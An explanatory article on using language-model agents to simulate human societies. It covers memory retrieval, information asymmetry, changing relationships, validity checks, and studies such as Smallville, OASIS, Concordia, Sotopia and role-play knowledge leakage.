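# Simulating human society with language-model agents under hidden information and changing relationships

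## What it means to simulate a society with language models

A social simulation is a computer program in which many simulated people interact, step by step, while a researcher observes how the whole group behaves. Social scientists use these programs to study events they cannot easily stage with real people, such as how a city divides along racial lines or how a false story spreads. Since 2023, a growing number of them have used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to produce what each simulated person says and does. Researchers disagree about whether we can learn anything about real people from the resulting behaviour, and the answer depends a good deal on how the simulation works.

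### From written rules to language models

The older kind of program, the agent-based model, simulates individuals, called agents, that each have a few stored facts about themselves and hand-written rules for what to do next. The researcher runs them together to see what pattern the population produces. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) scattered counters of two kinds over a board. If fewer than half of a counter's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest vacant square where at least half would be. On one board, the average share of like neighbours rose from 53% to about 83% for one kind and from 46% to 80% for the other, though the rule required only half.

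Anyone can read that rule, and Schelling told readers they could repeat the exercise with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a big sheet of paper. But Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that researchers using the older method had to encode by hand how an agent decides to cooperate, whom it talks to, what it remembers and how its preferences change. Critics complained that modellers often took these rules from their own intuition, with no clear link to data or theory. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) write in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that the method stalled after 2010, partly for that reason, as data on real behaviour became plentiful.

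A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In the new simulations, the researcher writes a persona, which describes a person's age, job, traits and views, and the model's continuation supplies that person's words and choices. From here on, "agent" means a simulated person of this kind, unless it is called a classic agent. Classic agents exchanged abstract signals and had no background knowledge of the world. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with language-model agents, which gossip, persuade, misunderstand and negotiate in ordinary language. The populations range from the 25 residents of Smallville, a virtual town from 2023, to a social-media simulator that supports up to a million agents.

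A researcher who uses language models gives up the ability to see the rule behind an agent's behavior. Billions of numerical parameters shape a model's reply, and nobody can say with confidence why a given prompt (the text that the model receives) yields one answer and not another. The simulation also still rests on assumptions, even without written rules. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that these assumptions move into the prompts, the order of turns and the software interface, where they are harder to inspect.

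### One round of a simulation

A run is one execution of a simulation, from its starting state to its end. It consists of many rounds, and ordinary code carries out most of each round.

Suppose an agent called Ruth is due to act. The environment, the part of the program that tracks the simulated world, assembles her prompt from her persona, some stored memories, a description of where she is and who else is there, and usually a list of the actions available to her. The program sends this prompt to the language model, which returns a reply, perhaps a line of dialogue with a command attached. The program then parses the reply to find an action it can carry out, such as sending a message to a particular person. It adds the message to the recipient's memory and to Ruth's own, and may update its record of their relationship. The model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever Ruth "remembers" next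 time is text that the program saved and put back into her prompt.

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly minimal working example. It uses Schelling's model on a 20-by-20 grid, where all but one of the agents follow the written rule. The remaining agent's prompt describes a member of a "Blue Team" or a "Red Team" with a passion for that colour, and lists one sentence from each neighbour, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". The language model affects the simulation only by requesting one of two functions for each neighbour, to count it as similar or different. The program executes the requests, calculates the share of similar neighbours and moves the agent if that share is below 0.7.

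The smallest of the four models that Blando and colleagues tried failed even at this, picking the wrong counter every time for a plain sentence about the sky. The next smallest failed when it had to classify three neighbours at once. The two larger models passed every check. With one of the larger models, the simulation produced the same curve as the original, and the share of contented agents rose from about 0.65 to about 1 within 60 steps. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the written rule.

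That is very wasteful for counting neighbours, but Blando and colleagues chose such a simple task only to isolate the effect of replacing the rule. Using a language model starts to make sense when nobody knows how to write the rule, such as one for whether a person will pass on a secret.

Li and Tao set out the general case formally. At time $t$ the environment has a state $e_t$ and the network of relationships a state $g_t$. Each agent $i$ has a mental state $m_t^i$, which holds its memories, beliefs and preferences. A visibility mechanism determines what the agent observes, $o_t^i$, and a scheduler picks who acts in this round. For each agent on that list, the model draws an action:

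$$a_t^i \sim P_i(\cdot \mid o_t^i, m_t^i; \ell_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the technical configuration, which consists of the model, prompt template and tools. An update function then produces the agent's next mental state, and a transition rule uses all the agents' actions together to produce $e_{t+1}$ and $g_{t+1}$.

In the formula, an agent's action depends only on its own observation and mental state. The formula can therefore represent information asymmetry (also called information opacity), where agents know different things and cannot see each other's knowledge, goals or feelings. Li and Tao model this asymmetry through the visibility mechanism, though two agents who make the same observation can still know different things because they remember different past events. The network $g_t$ consists of ties, each a relationship between two agents with a sign (friendly or hostile) or a strength.

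### A rumour among five acquaintances

An invented example shows why hidden information and changing relationships matter. Marta, Ivo, Lena, Ruth and Omar work in the same building, and the program scores every tie from −5 (hostile) to 5 (close). Marta's tie to Ivo is 4. She tells him in confidence that she has applied for a job in another city. Only Marta's and Ivo's prompts now contain the news.

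Ivo has lunch with Lena on Monday and with Omar on Tuesday. His tie to Lena is 4 and his tie to Omar is −2, and each score appears in his prompt as a line about how he feels towards that person. The model's replies have him tell Lena all of Marta's secret but talk to Omar only about football. Lena passes the news to Ruth without saying that it is a secret, and on Thursday Ruth congratulates Marta in the corridor. Marta's memory records that she told only Ivo, so the model's reply has her blame him, and the program cuts her tie to him from 4 to −1. When Marta gets the job, she tells Ruth first. Omar doesn't find out until the farewell party because nobody much likes him.

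An omniscient simulation removes this asymmetry by letting a single model or every agent see all characters' private information. Ruth's prompt would already mark the news as secret, Marta would know who had leaked it before anyone spoke to her, and Omar would know as much as Lena, so there would be no rumour to study. A milder form of this problem arises when a researcher writes an announcement into every agent's prompt at the start. Li and Tao object that this treats agents as aware of information just because it exists, and so decides in advance who has heard it.

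If the program keeps information hidden but never updates relationships, the news still travels from Ivo to Lena to Ruth. But Marta keeps confiding in Ivo the following week as though nothing had happened, and her next secret takes the same path. Who hears a secret depends on who trusts whom, and passing it on changes that trust, so a simulation that gets one of these wrong will eventually get the other wrong too.

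### Two reasons to build one

Some researchers use agents as proxies for people, to learn how a rumour would spread among real colleagues or how a new moderation policy would affect a platform. The simulation stands in for an experiment that would be slow, expensive or unethical.

Others want to study societies of AI agents for their own sake. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that these societies deserve their own science. They set four conditions that a population must meet to count as a society, none of which requires the agents to resemble humans. Each agent must pursue its own objectives, shared rules must bind all the agents, they must make their own decisions, and enough of them must interact for long enough to produce patterns that no individual explains.

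The two aims are easy to confuse because one experiment can serve both. Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, discusses work by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) in which populations of language-model agents interacted repeatedly and settled on shared names without any central authority. The populations developed strong biases that no single agent had at the outset, and a committed minority, once large enough, could overturn the convention. These results are direct evidence of how the AI agents behaved, but as an account of how human conventions form they are a hypothesis that still has to be tested on people. In Bülbül's view, it would be a scientific mistake to assume that when an agent writes "I trust you", the words carry the meaning they have between humans.

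On Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents only, agents reportedly produced governance structures, token economies and even a religion. Li and Tao count the site among the demonstrations that have encouraged people to think role-play is converging on human behaviour. But *MoltNet* (2026) cites an analysis of activity patterns on the site that traced many of the viral episodes back to humans.

From here on, we evaluate the proxy aim. We discuss how AI agents behave among themselves only where it bears on that aim.

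### Three questions about validity

A simulation that stands in for people is valid to the extent that its output matches what people do, arises for the same reasons, and holds up under changes to the setup that should not matter.

Researchers have not settled on a measure of how well a simulated society matches a real one, as *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) acknowledges. That paper's only measure of realism is a classifier, a program trained to tell human discussion threads from simulated ones, and a simulated thread counts as more realistic the harder it is to identify. This is a reasonable test of whether the text reads like human text, but it doesn't show whether opinions in the simulated group change as they would in a real one. Testing that requires a human benchmark, meaning measured data from real people. Researchers also have to specify whether they are comparing at the individual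 level, to see whether single agents choose as people do, or at the group level, to see whether the population produces the patterns found in real populations. The result can also depend on which part of an interaction they compare. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents matched the opening of human interactions but not their later course.

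A model can match reality for the wrong reasons. Schelling's board ends up resembling the map of an American city, yet Schelling said that the model omitted at least two main processes, organised discrimination and sorting by wealth and education, and that individual choice might rank third behind them as a subject. An online notebook entry, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the way racial segregation arose in the United States. Larooij and Törnberg make the general point that an agent-based model offers a sufficient explanation, not a necessary one. It can show that a mechanism would be enough to produce a pattern, but other mechanisms might produce the same pattern, and the match alone is not evidence for one over another.

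Language models make this worse because their training text includes the social-science literature. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that when agents converge on a norm, it is unclear whether the norm emerged from their interaction or the model retrieved it from its training. In the office rumour, Omar may be the last to hear because of the agents' ties to him, or because stories about an unpopular colleague usually go that way. In the second case, the tie scores had no effect, and the researcher has learned only about a pattern in stories.

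Ye and colleagues call the remaining test robustness, and they think the field has neglected it in favour of realism. Some of the changes they would test affect only presentation, such as writing the same persona as prose or bullet points, reordering equivalent instructions, or putting memories in another format. A conclusion that flips under these changes is an artefact. Other changes alter the design, such as using a different network or a different way of taking turns. These results are harder to judge, because one that depends on the network may be a discovery about networks. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which changes should matter. Li and Tao want results that stay the same when irrelevant prompt details change but still respond to the right interventions. For example, if Lena is still the first to hear the secret after Ivo's tie to her drops to −5, something is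 wrong with the simulation.

Schelling ran a check of this kind by hand. The order in which the counters moved greatly changed the particular arrangement on the board but had little effect on its general character, which is roughly what one would hope for. Similar stability is less reassuring with a language model, because a model that has memorised a textbook result may well return it however the prompt is worded.

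## How a simulated person remembers, plans and acts

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to select which parts of an agent's past to include in each prompt. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this that many later systems adapt. They tested it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, on the 25 residents of Smallville, a simulated town that resembles The Sims.

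Each resident began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's describes him as a pharmacist who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The program split his description at the semicolons and stored each phrase as one of his first memories.

### The memory stream

Everything an agent notices after that goes into its memory stream, a list of plain English sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty." Each entry includes the times when the program created it and last used it.

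The list soon outgrows the prompt, and a summary of it turns out to be too bland. Isabella Rodriguez works at the town's café, and when Park and colleagues asked what she was passionate about, an agent working from a summary talked about collaborations and cleanliness. So the program picks out individual memories instead, and scores every entry against the current situation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\,\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\,\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\,\text{relevance}$$

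The program multiplies a memory's recency score by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved that memory. The language model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up or a college acceptance). It gave a 2 to cleaning a room and an 8 to asking a crush out. For relevance, the program turns the memory and the situation into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measures how closely the two point in the same direction. It then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The program adds the top-scoring memories to the prompt until it is full.

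Take Ivo from the office rumour, at lunch with Lena, who has just asked how Marta is doing. Suppose he has only three memories, with these invented values:

| Memory | Hours since last use | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta told Ivo in confidence that she has applied for a job in another city | 48 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.46 + 0.88 + 1.00 | 2.34 |
| Ivo is queuing in the canteen | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.40 | 1.40 |
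| Ivo's sister has broken off her engagement | 100 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, it will contain the secret, and Ivo may tell it. If Lena asks about his family instead, the first and last similarities swap. The sister's engagement then scores 2.00, and the secret drops to last place with 1.34. Ivo keeps the secret only because it never reached his prompt, but someone reading the transcript could easily mistake this for loyalty.

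Over a two-day run, the raw recency value of a memory that is never retrieved falls only from 1 to about 0.79, but the formula rescales that small gap to span the full range from 0 to 1. Each retrieval of a memory also resets its recency, so a memory that has been retrieved once is more likely to be retrieved again. Park and colleagues left varying settings like these to future work. The format of the memories can also affect results.

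Agents often failed to retrieve the right memories, which matters for a study of who knows what. Rajiv, a painter, had heard that Sam was running for mayor, but told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but was unsure whether there was a party because he didn't recall anyone telling him about one.

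### Reflection and plans

An agent that remembers only its observations draws poor conclusions from them. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a simulated student, whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly talked to, because Wolfgang appeared in the most memories.

The remedy is reflection, in which the model draws conclusions from the agent's memories. Reflection starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The program gives the model the agent's 100 latest memories and asks for the three most salient questions they can answer. It retrieves memories for each question, then asks the model for five insights and the numbers identifying the memories that support them. The insights go into the stream as new memories, and later reflections can build on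 them. With reflections available, Klaus picked Maria, who shared his enthusiasm for research. But a mistaken insight enters the same stream as observations and can shape later insights.

Planning keeps a simulated person's actions consistent over the day. A model given only the time of day and Klaus's background will have him eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch is reasonable at each of those times. The program therefore prompts the model each morning for a rough agenda of five to eight items, then breaks it into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. It also stores the plan in the memory stream.

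At every step, the agent perceives what is nearby, and the model decides whether the agent should continue its plan or react. If John sees Eddy walking in the garden, the program retrieves what John knows about Eddy, and the model may have John ask Eddy about his music. The program then rewrites the rest of John's plan. The model writes each line of their conversation from a separate prompt containing the speaker's memories of the other person and the dialogue so far.

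### Two days in Smallville

Park and colleagues let the town run for two game days and followed two pieces of news. At the start, only Sam knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she wanted to give a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 8 of the 25 agents (32%) knew about the candidacy and 13 (52%) knew about the party. The researchers traced every agent's claim to know the news to a conversation in its memory stream, which confirmed that no agent had made it up.

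They also asked each agent whether it knew of the others, and counted a tie between two agents if each knew of the other. The network's density, the share of possible ties that exist, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs among the 25 agents. Density here measures only acquaintance, so two agents who loathe each other would still have a tie. Of the 453 answers about other agents, 6 (1.3%) were hallucinated.

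Smaller embellishments were harder to count. Isabella correctly reported Sam's candidacy but added that he would make an announcement the next day, though nobody had told her this. Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*.

Five of the twelve agents invited to the party came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had a conflicting commitment. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. People miss parties this way too, but it may also be a software fault if the invitation reached the memory stream and never reached the daily plan.

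The residents were also extremely polite. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests helpfully. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no. Later she said she was very interested in literature. News may well spread faster among such agreeable residents than in a real town.

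### What the believability ratings measure

To test how believable individual agents were, Park and colleagues interviewed them about their identity, memories, plans, reactions and reflections. Then 100 online participants each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five sets of answers by believability. One set came from the full design and three came from versions with parts removed, all using the memories that the full design had accumulated. A crowdworker who had watched the same agent's replay wrote the fifth set in character. The researchers converted the rankings to ratings with TrueSkill, a method related to the chess rating system.

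| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. Park and colleagues report a gap of eight standard deviations between the full design and the version without memory. The standard deviation here is TrueSkill's uncertainty about a rating, which shrinks as rankings accumulate, and not a measure of how much the raters disagreed.

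The rankings are decent evidence that the parts of the design have an effect. Raters could inspect the agent's memories, so an answer that contradicted them had a good chance of being ranked lower.

The ratings are weak evidence about people. They measure whether an answer fits what a viewer expects of such a character, which is the right test for animated Disney characters, to which Park and colleagues compare their agents. The human answers came fourth, which would be strange if the scale measured closeness to human behaviour. However, the crowdworkers were playing fictional villagers rather than answering as themselves, and Park and colleagues intended their answers only as a check of basic competence.

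Rating answers one at a time also misses faults of the whole population. A town of 25 people who all reply as politely as Isabella would not be believable, even though each of her replies is. Checking the town's behavior would require a record of how many guests come to a party like hers in a real town, or how far news of it travels in two days. Without one, nobody can tell whether 52% is too high or too low. Later researchers built agents from interviews with real individuals partly to have something to compare the agents with.

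### Awareness of what others intend

Smallville's agents knew about each other only what the program happened to retrieve. *Project Sid* (2024) placed agents in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The developer, Altera, added a dedicated module for working out what other agents feel and intend, then removed it to see what changed.

Altera's agents run about ten modules at once, so that slow planning doesn't hold up a quick reply. But the modules can then contradict each other. For example, when one agent asks another for a pickaxe, the second agent's talking module might answer "Sure thing!" while its acting module sends it off exploring. The first agent may then try to mine with a pickaxe it doesn't have. To prevent such contradictions, a single controller in each agent makes the main decisions from a filtered summary of the agent's state and passes them to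 the modules that talk and move.

In one experiment, 30 agents spent 20 minutes in a village, all with the same personality and instruction to survive and create an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent set itself a goal from a prompt that included what the others were doing. The agents became farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths, and mostly stuck to these roles. Without the social module, they kept changing roles and ended up much alike.

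The effect is real but fairly unsurprising, because the agents started with identical personas and the notes about other agents were one of the few things that could make their prompts differ. The experiment shows that these agents need to see what others are doing before they divide up work, but it doesn't test whether people specialise for that reason.

A second experiment ran 50 agents with distinct personalities for over four hours and compared each agent's "true" likeability with its reputation, meaning how likeable the other agents found it. A language model scored the first from the agent's traits and the second from the other agents' notes, with no human judgement of likeability. For each extra point of "true" likeability, an agent's reputation rose by 0.373 points with the module and by 0.161 without it, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. So the module helped agents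 recover what the researchers had written into each other's personas.

Altera's larger claims about civilisation need more caution. In a tax experiment, 25 agents paid the required 20% of their belongings with no police to enforce the tax, which real taxpayers would be less likely to do. After three anti-tax campaigners swayed a vote to lower the rate, average payments fell to 9%.

In a run with 500 agents, 20 "priests" spread Pastafarianism, a joke religion, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours. But an agent was counted as a convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", or as an indirect convert if it said "pasta" or "spaghetti", and converts were never removed from the count, so the total could not fall. Altera acknowledges that models trained on human knowledge cannot show how something like democracy would arise for the first time.

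### Memory designs in 2026

Researchers disagree about how much of the Smallville architecture a simulation needs. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) argues that rule-of-thumb retrieval is often brittle. Over a long run, it loses information that decisions depend on, and the simulated trends drift away from real ones. *The Energy Society* (2026), a study of cooperation under survival pressure, instead gives each agent a plain log of past actions, citing earlier work by Dai and colleagues in which such logs were enough to produce rich social dynamics. Both could be right, since a log is enough in a simple setting, but agents in a town that runs for months need some way to choose which memories to use.

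*AIvilization v0* (2026), a good example of the more elaborate current systems, uses agents that remember, reflect and plan, but checks each plan before the agent acts on it. In Smallville, agents sometimes walked into shops after closing time or into an occupied bathroom, because the model's input didn't include the rules against doing so. In *AIvilization v0*, an action simulator first tests the planned steps against the rules of the world. If a step fails, the program tries a local repair, and makes a new plan only when local repairs don't work.

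The agent's memory has a fast part that records what it has just done and a slow part that condenses experience into a profile, which changes as the agent deals with others. This evolving persona suits a study of changing relationships better than a fixed paragraph does, but it also lets errors build up. Human users can steer an agent through the same profile, so a researcher who wants to explain a change in an agent has to separate the users' influence from that of the other agents.

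Some platforms now also automate the researcher's work. The system in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) designs an experiment, simulates the participants, analyses the results and writes the report, and people can intervene at each stage. According to a comparison of platforms in *SocioVerse2* (2026), AgentSociety, a simulated city, is checked against real data, and its successor, AgentSociety 2, is checked by reproducing earlier studies. The second check is easier to pass if the model's training data described those studies.

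### What a million agents give up

The Smallville run, with 25 agents, took several days and cost thousands of dollars. Simulated populations have grown quickly since. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) lists AgentSociety with 10,000 agents, the general-purpose platform GenSim with up to 100,000, and the social-media simulator OASIS with a million.

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a million agents by having each one do much less. A recommendation system picks the posts an agent sees, and the agent chooses among actions such as liking, reposting, following or doing nothing. Its memory holds the posts it has seen, its past actions and its reasons for them. The text is generated by a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run in many copies. Even so, the million-agent run used 24 high-end graphics processors for up to a week.

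That run lasted 60 steps, and at each step an ordinary agent had a 1% chance of getting a turn. That is an average of 0.6 turns per agent, and about 55% of the million agents would never have acted. At the platform's usual three minutes per step, the run covered three hours of simulated time. By comparison, Smallville's residents each made dozens of decisions over two simulated days.

Yang and colleagues compared their simulation with real data in much smaller runs. They recreated 198 real cascades of Twitter posts, each with 100 to 700 users, and the simulated curves were off by around 30%. The number of users who joined in was about right on average, but the chains of reposts were too short. On a simulated Reddit, when a comment started with a dislike, agents disliked it further, whereas people had tended to push its score back up. For the million-agent run, the researchers wrote four false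 news stories to compare with four true ones, and the false ones drew more posts. No real users had seen the false stories, so there was no real cascade to compare with the result.

The number of agents sometimes changes a simulation's results. When Yang and colleagues showed agents false posts, an initial dislike had no visible effect among 100 agents but a clear effect among 10,000. Only a comparison with human data could show whether the effect also occurs among people.

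In *S2-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) constructed 500 million personas from survey data and had 12 million simulated households each decide, under two sets of conditions, whether to put off a large purchase or borrow for it. The 24 million choices took just under four hours on 14 graphics processors. The model has 421 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the one in OASIS, and it scores the listed options instead of writing text. An ordinary accounting program then works out the household's next twelve months.

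These households have no conversations or ties, and each makes its choice without any memory of earlier ones, so rumours could not spread among them and quarrels could not start. But Li and colleagues can test the model against many recorded answers from real people. On financial questions, it chose the recorded answer 74.6% of the time for people left out of its training data. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 71.8%, so knowing about the individual household added less than three percentage points. In a separate test on 1,060 real households, a larger model in the same family predicted yearly spending slightly better than a formula for perfectly rational households, with an average error 3.4% smaller. Its average forecast was still 19.7% below what the households spent.

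## Restricting what each agent knows

News could spread through Smallville only because most residents didn't know it at first. To give agents secrets, a researcher therefore has to decide which text goes into each agent's prompt and make sure the program includes only that text.

### How a program keeps a secret

The usual method is to give each agent a separate prompt with a private goal. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) prints full prompts from Sotopia, an environment in which two characters meet and each pursues a goal through conversation. In one scenario, Donovan Reeves meets Benjamin Jackson at a party. Donovan's prompt describes his personality and lists five of his friends with their hobbies and employers. His goal is to find out whether he and Benjamin have a friend in common without just listing names. The prompt gives Benjamin's goal only as "Unknown".

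Each character also has a secret. Zhou and colleagues describe a set-up where each model sees only its own character's information, but Donovan's prompt as printed includes Benjamin's secret, that he descends from an oil tycoon. This may be an error in the appendix, but someone who read only the dialogue would probably never notice it.

Separate prompts settle what agents know at the start. After that, something has to decide who notices each new event. In Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, a controller called the game master does this, named after the storyteller in games like Dungeons & Dragons. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, put it in charge of the full state of the world. An agent describes in a sentence what it is trying to do. The game master, which also runs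 on a language model, decides what happens and then what each agent observes:

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{o}^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1}))$$

Here $a_t$ is the attempted action and $e_t$ the resulting event. The text $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the game master's description of the current state of the world, such as where everyone is and how much money they have, and the functions $f^e$ and $f^o$ turn it into prompts. The game master updates this description after the event and then writes $\mathbf{o}^i_{t+1}$, the observation for agent $i$. If it judges that an agent didn't observe the event, it sends that agent nothing.

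Suppose Marta tells Ivo her secret in the canteen while Lena queues nearby. Ivo receives an observation of this, but Omar, two floors up, doesn't. The language model's output determines whether Lena overhears, and one lenient ruling would expose the secret on the first day. For quantities such as money or votes, the game master keeps exact records and checks actions against them.

The library's later version, described in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), gives researchers more control over what each agent knows. They can build the game master from parts, and either leave a decision to the language model or fix it in ordinary code. They also decide whether agents act all at once, in turn or whenever they choose. This affects secrecy too. In a sealed auction, for example, the second bidder must not see the first bid.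 *Echoing* (2025) separates its agents more strictly. They share only messages, and no agent can read another's tools, results or reasoning.

A program can still leak private information by showing every agent the same observation. YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTOPIA-TOM* that the original Sotopia sent one shared observation to all agents at each turn. This does no harm with two characters, since each hears whatever the other says. With three, Omar would learn what Ivo told Lena privately over lunch. YS and colleagues added private messages and had the program write a separate observation for each agent. Showing every agent the full network of ties would leak information in a similar way.

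### One writer for every part

A simulation leaks far more when one model writes everybody's lines. To measure the effect, Zhou and colleagues ran Sotopia's 90 scenarios, with its cast of 40 characters, in three modes:

- In AGENTS mode, two separate agents take turns and each sees only its own side.
- In SCRIPT mode, one model sees everything and writes the whole conversation at once.
- In MINDREADERS mode, two separate agents take turns, but each prompt also contains the other character's goal and secrets.

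The simulations used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both 2023 models. Each model ran 450 simulations in each mode, with five pairs of characters per scenario. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters had achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

| Mode | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| MINDREADERS | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| SCRIPT | 8.44 | 8.40 |

Unlike in AGENTS mode, the model in SCRIPT mode both sees and controls both sides. The middle row helps separate these two effects. Seeing both sides closes about a third of the gap between the modes for GPT-3.5 and nearly nine tenths of it for Mixtral.

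The kind of task also matters. When two strangers look for a mutual friend, success depends almost entirely on information, and MINDREADERS scored about as well as SCRIPT. In one example, Donovan and Benjamin each have five friends, and only Jacob is on both lists. In a SCRIPT conversation, Donovan makes small talk and then asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob, which would be a lucky guess if he knew only his own five friends. On average, the mutual friend's name first came up 13% of the way through SCRIPT conversations and 39% of the way through AGENTS conversations.

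In bargaining, MINDREADERS did significantly worse than SCRIPT. SCRIPT conversations ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for AGENTS conversations.

### A chair for sale

In one Sotopia scenario, a seller offers an antique chair for $100, and a buyer has the private goal of getting it for $80. To illustrate why some sales don't happen, we can add two invented limits. The buyer would pay up to $90 and the seller would accept as little as $85, so any price between those limits would suit both.

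In AGENTS mode, the buyer's prompt contains the asking price and her own limit. She opens at $70. The seller's prompt gives no hint of her limit, so he comes down only to $97. She goes up to $78 and bluffs that this is her final offer. He can't tell that she is bluffing, and replies that he would rather keep the chair than sell it for less than $95. She leaves without it, as many real buyers do.

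In SCRIPT mode, the model is given both the buyer's $90 and the seller's $85 from the start. The buyer admires the carving and asks if the seller would take $80. The seller offers $88, and they agree without either having to find out anything about the other.

MINDREADERS mode shows why information alone doesn't produce a deal. The buyer's prompt now contains the seller's minimum, so she offers $85 and has no reason to go higher. The seller can see her maximum and holds out for $90. They are $5 apart, and no single author is writing both sides to make them agree.

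Zhou and colleagues conclude that SCRIPT mode greatly overstates how well models achieve social goals. They are right about models, but their study has no human benchmark for how often buyers and sellers reach a deal.

Human raters also found SCRIPT conversations more natural than AGENTS ones, which were long-winded. So Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on 1,252 conversations it had written in SCRIPT mode, then put it back into AGENTS mode. Its replies became shorter, raters no longer clearly preferred the scripts, and its goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93.

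But the fine-tuned model had mostly learned bad habits. The share of bargaining sessions that ended in a sale rose from 30% to 93%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to an agreeable style rather than negotiating skill. The model barely improved on the mutual-friend task. In one conversation, the fine-tuned agent playing Donovan asks about Chris, then Demetrius, guessing names as confidently as characters do in the scripts, but without seeing the other man's list of friends.

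Readers often can't tell which mode a study used. Zhou and colleagues had to look through Smallville's code to learn that its first version generated conversations in something close to SCRIPT mode. They propose that every study publish a "simulation card" stating, among other things, what the agents could see of each other.

### Facts a character should not have

Using separate agents doesn't solve the problem if an agent's prompt includes a fact and a note that its character doesn't know it. Suppose a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The model receives the Spanish sentence and can translate it.

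Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, built 480 scenes of this kind. Each has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. The score is

$$D = I(\text{target}) - I(\text{foil}),$$

where the first term is 1 if the reply names something from its own scene and the second is 1 if it names something from the twin. Lucky guesses cancel out across the pair, so an average of 100 percentage points would mean that every reply gave the secret away.

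Across 11 open-weight models, the average was 67 points for speech in a foreign language and 72 for speech that the prompt marked as inaudible. Most of the models could state the boundary correctly when Zhang asked them about it separately. One character said it couldn't understand the speech, then revealed its topic in the same reply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." The leaks also changed what characters did, such as where they went to search.

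The best proprietary models have largely overcome this. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 leaked at most 1 point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 36 in one condition, though more reasoning effort cut its score in another from 26 to 3. But a model that doesn't leak in one prompt format may leak in another. When Zhang changed how the prompt presented the scene, Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage rose from 0 to 21 points. Changing only the layout of the scene's data raised leakage in the open-weight Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62. This is a problem for large simulations, which tend to run on small open models.

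Keeping the secret out of the prompt works much better than asking the model to ignore it. Zhang replaced each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." This cut the average leak in the open-weight models from 61 points to zero. Deleting the event also stopped the leak, but the characters rarely mentioned that anything had happened. When models had to filter the scene themselves, some removed facts the character should have known. Keeping secrets out of the prompt depends on the program having a correct record of who could perceive what.

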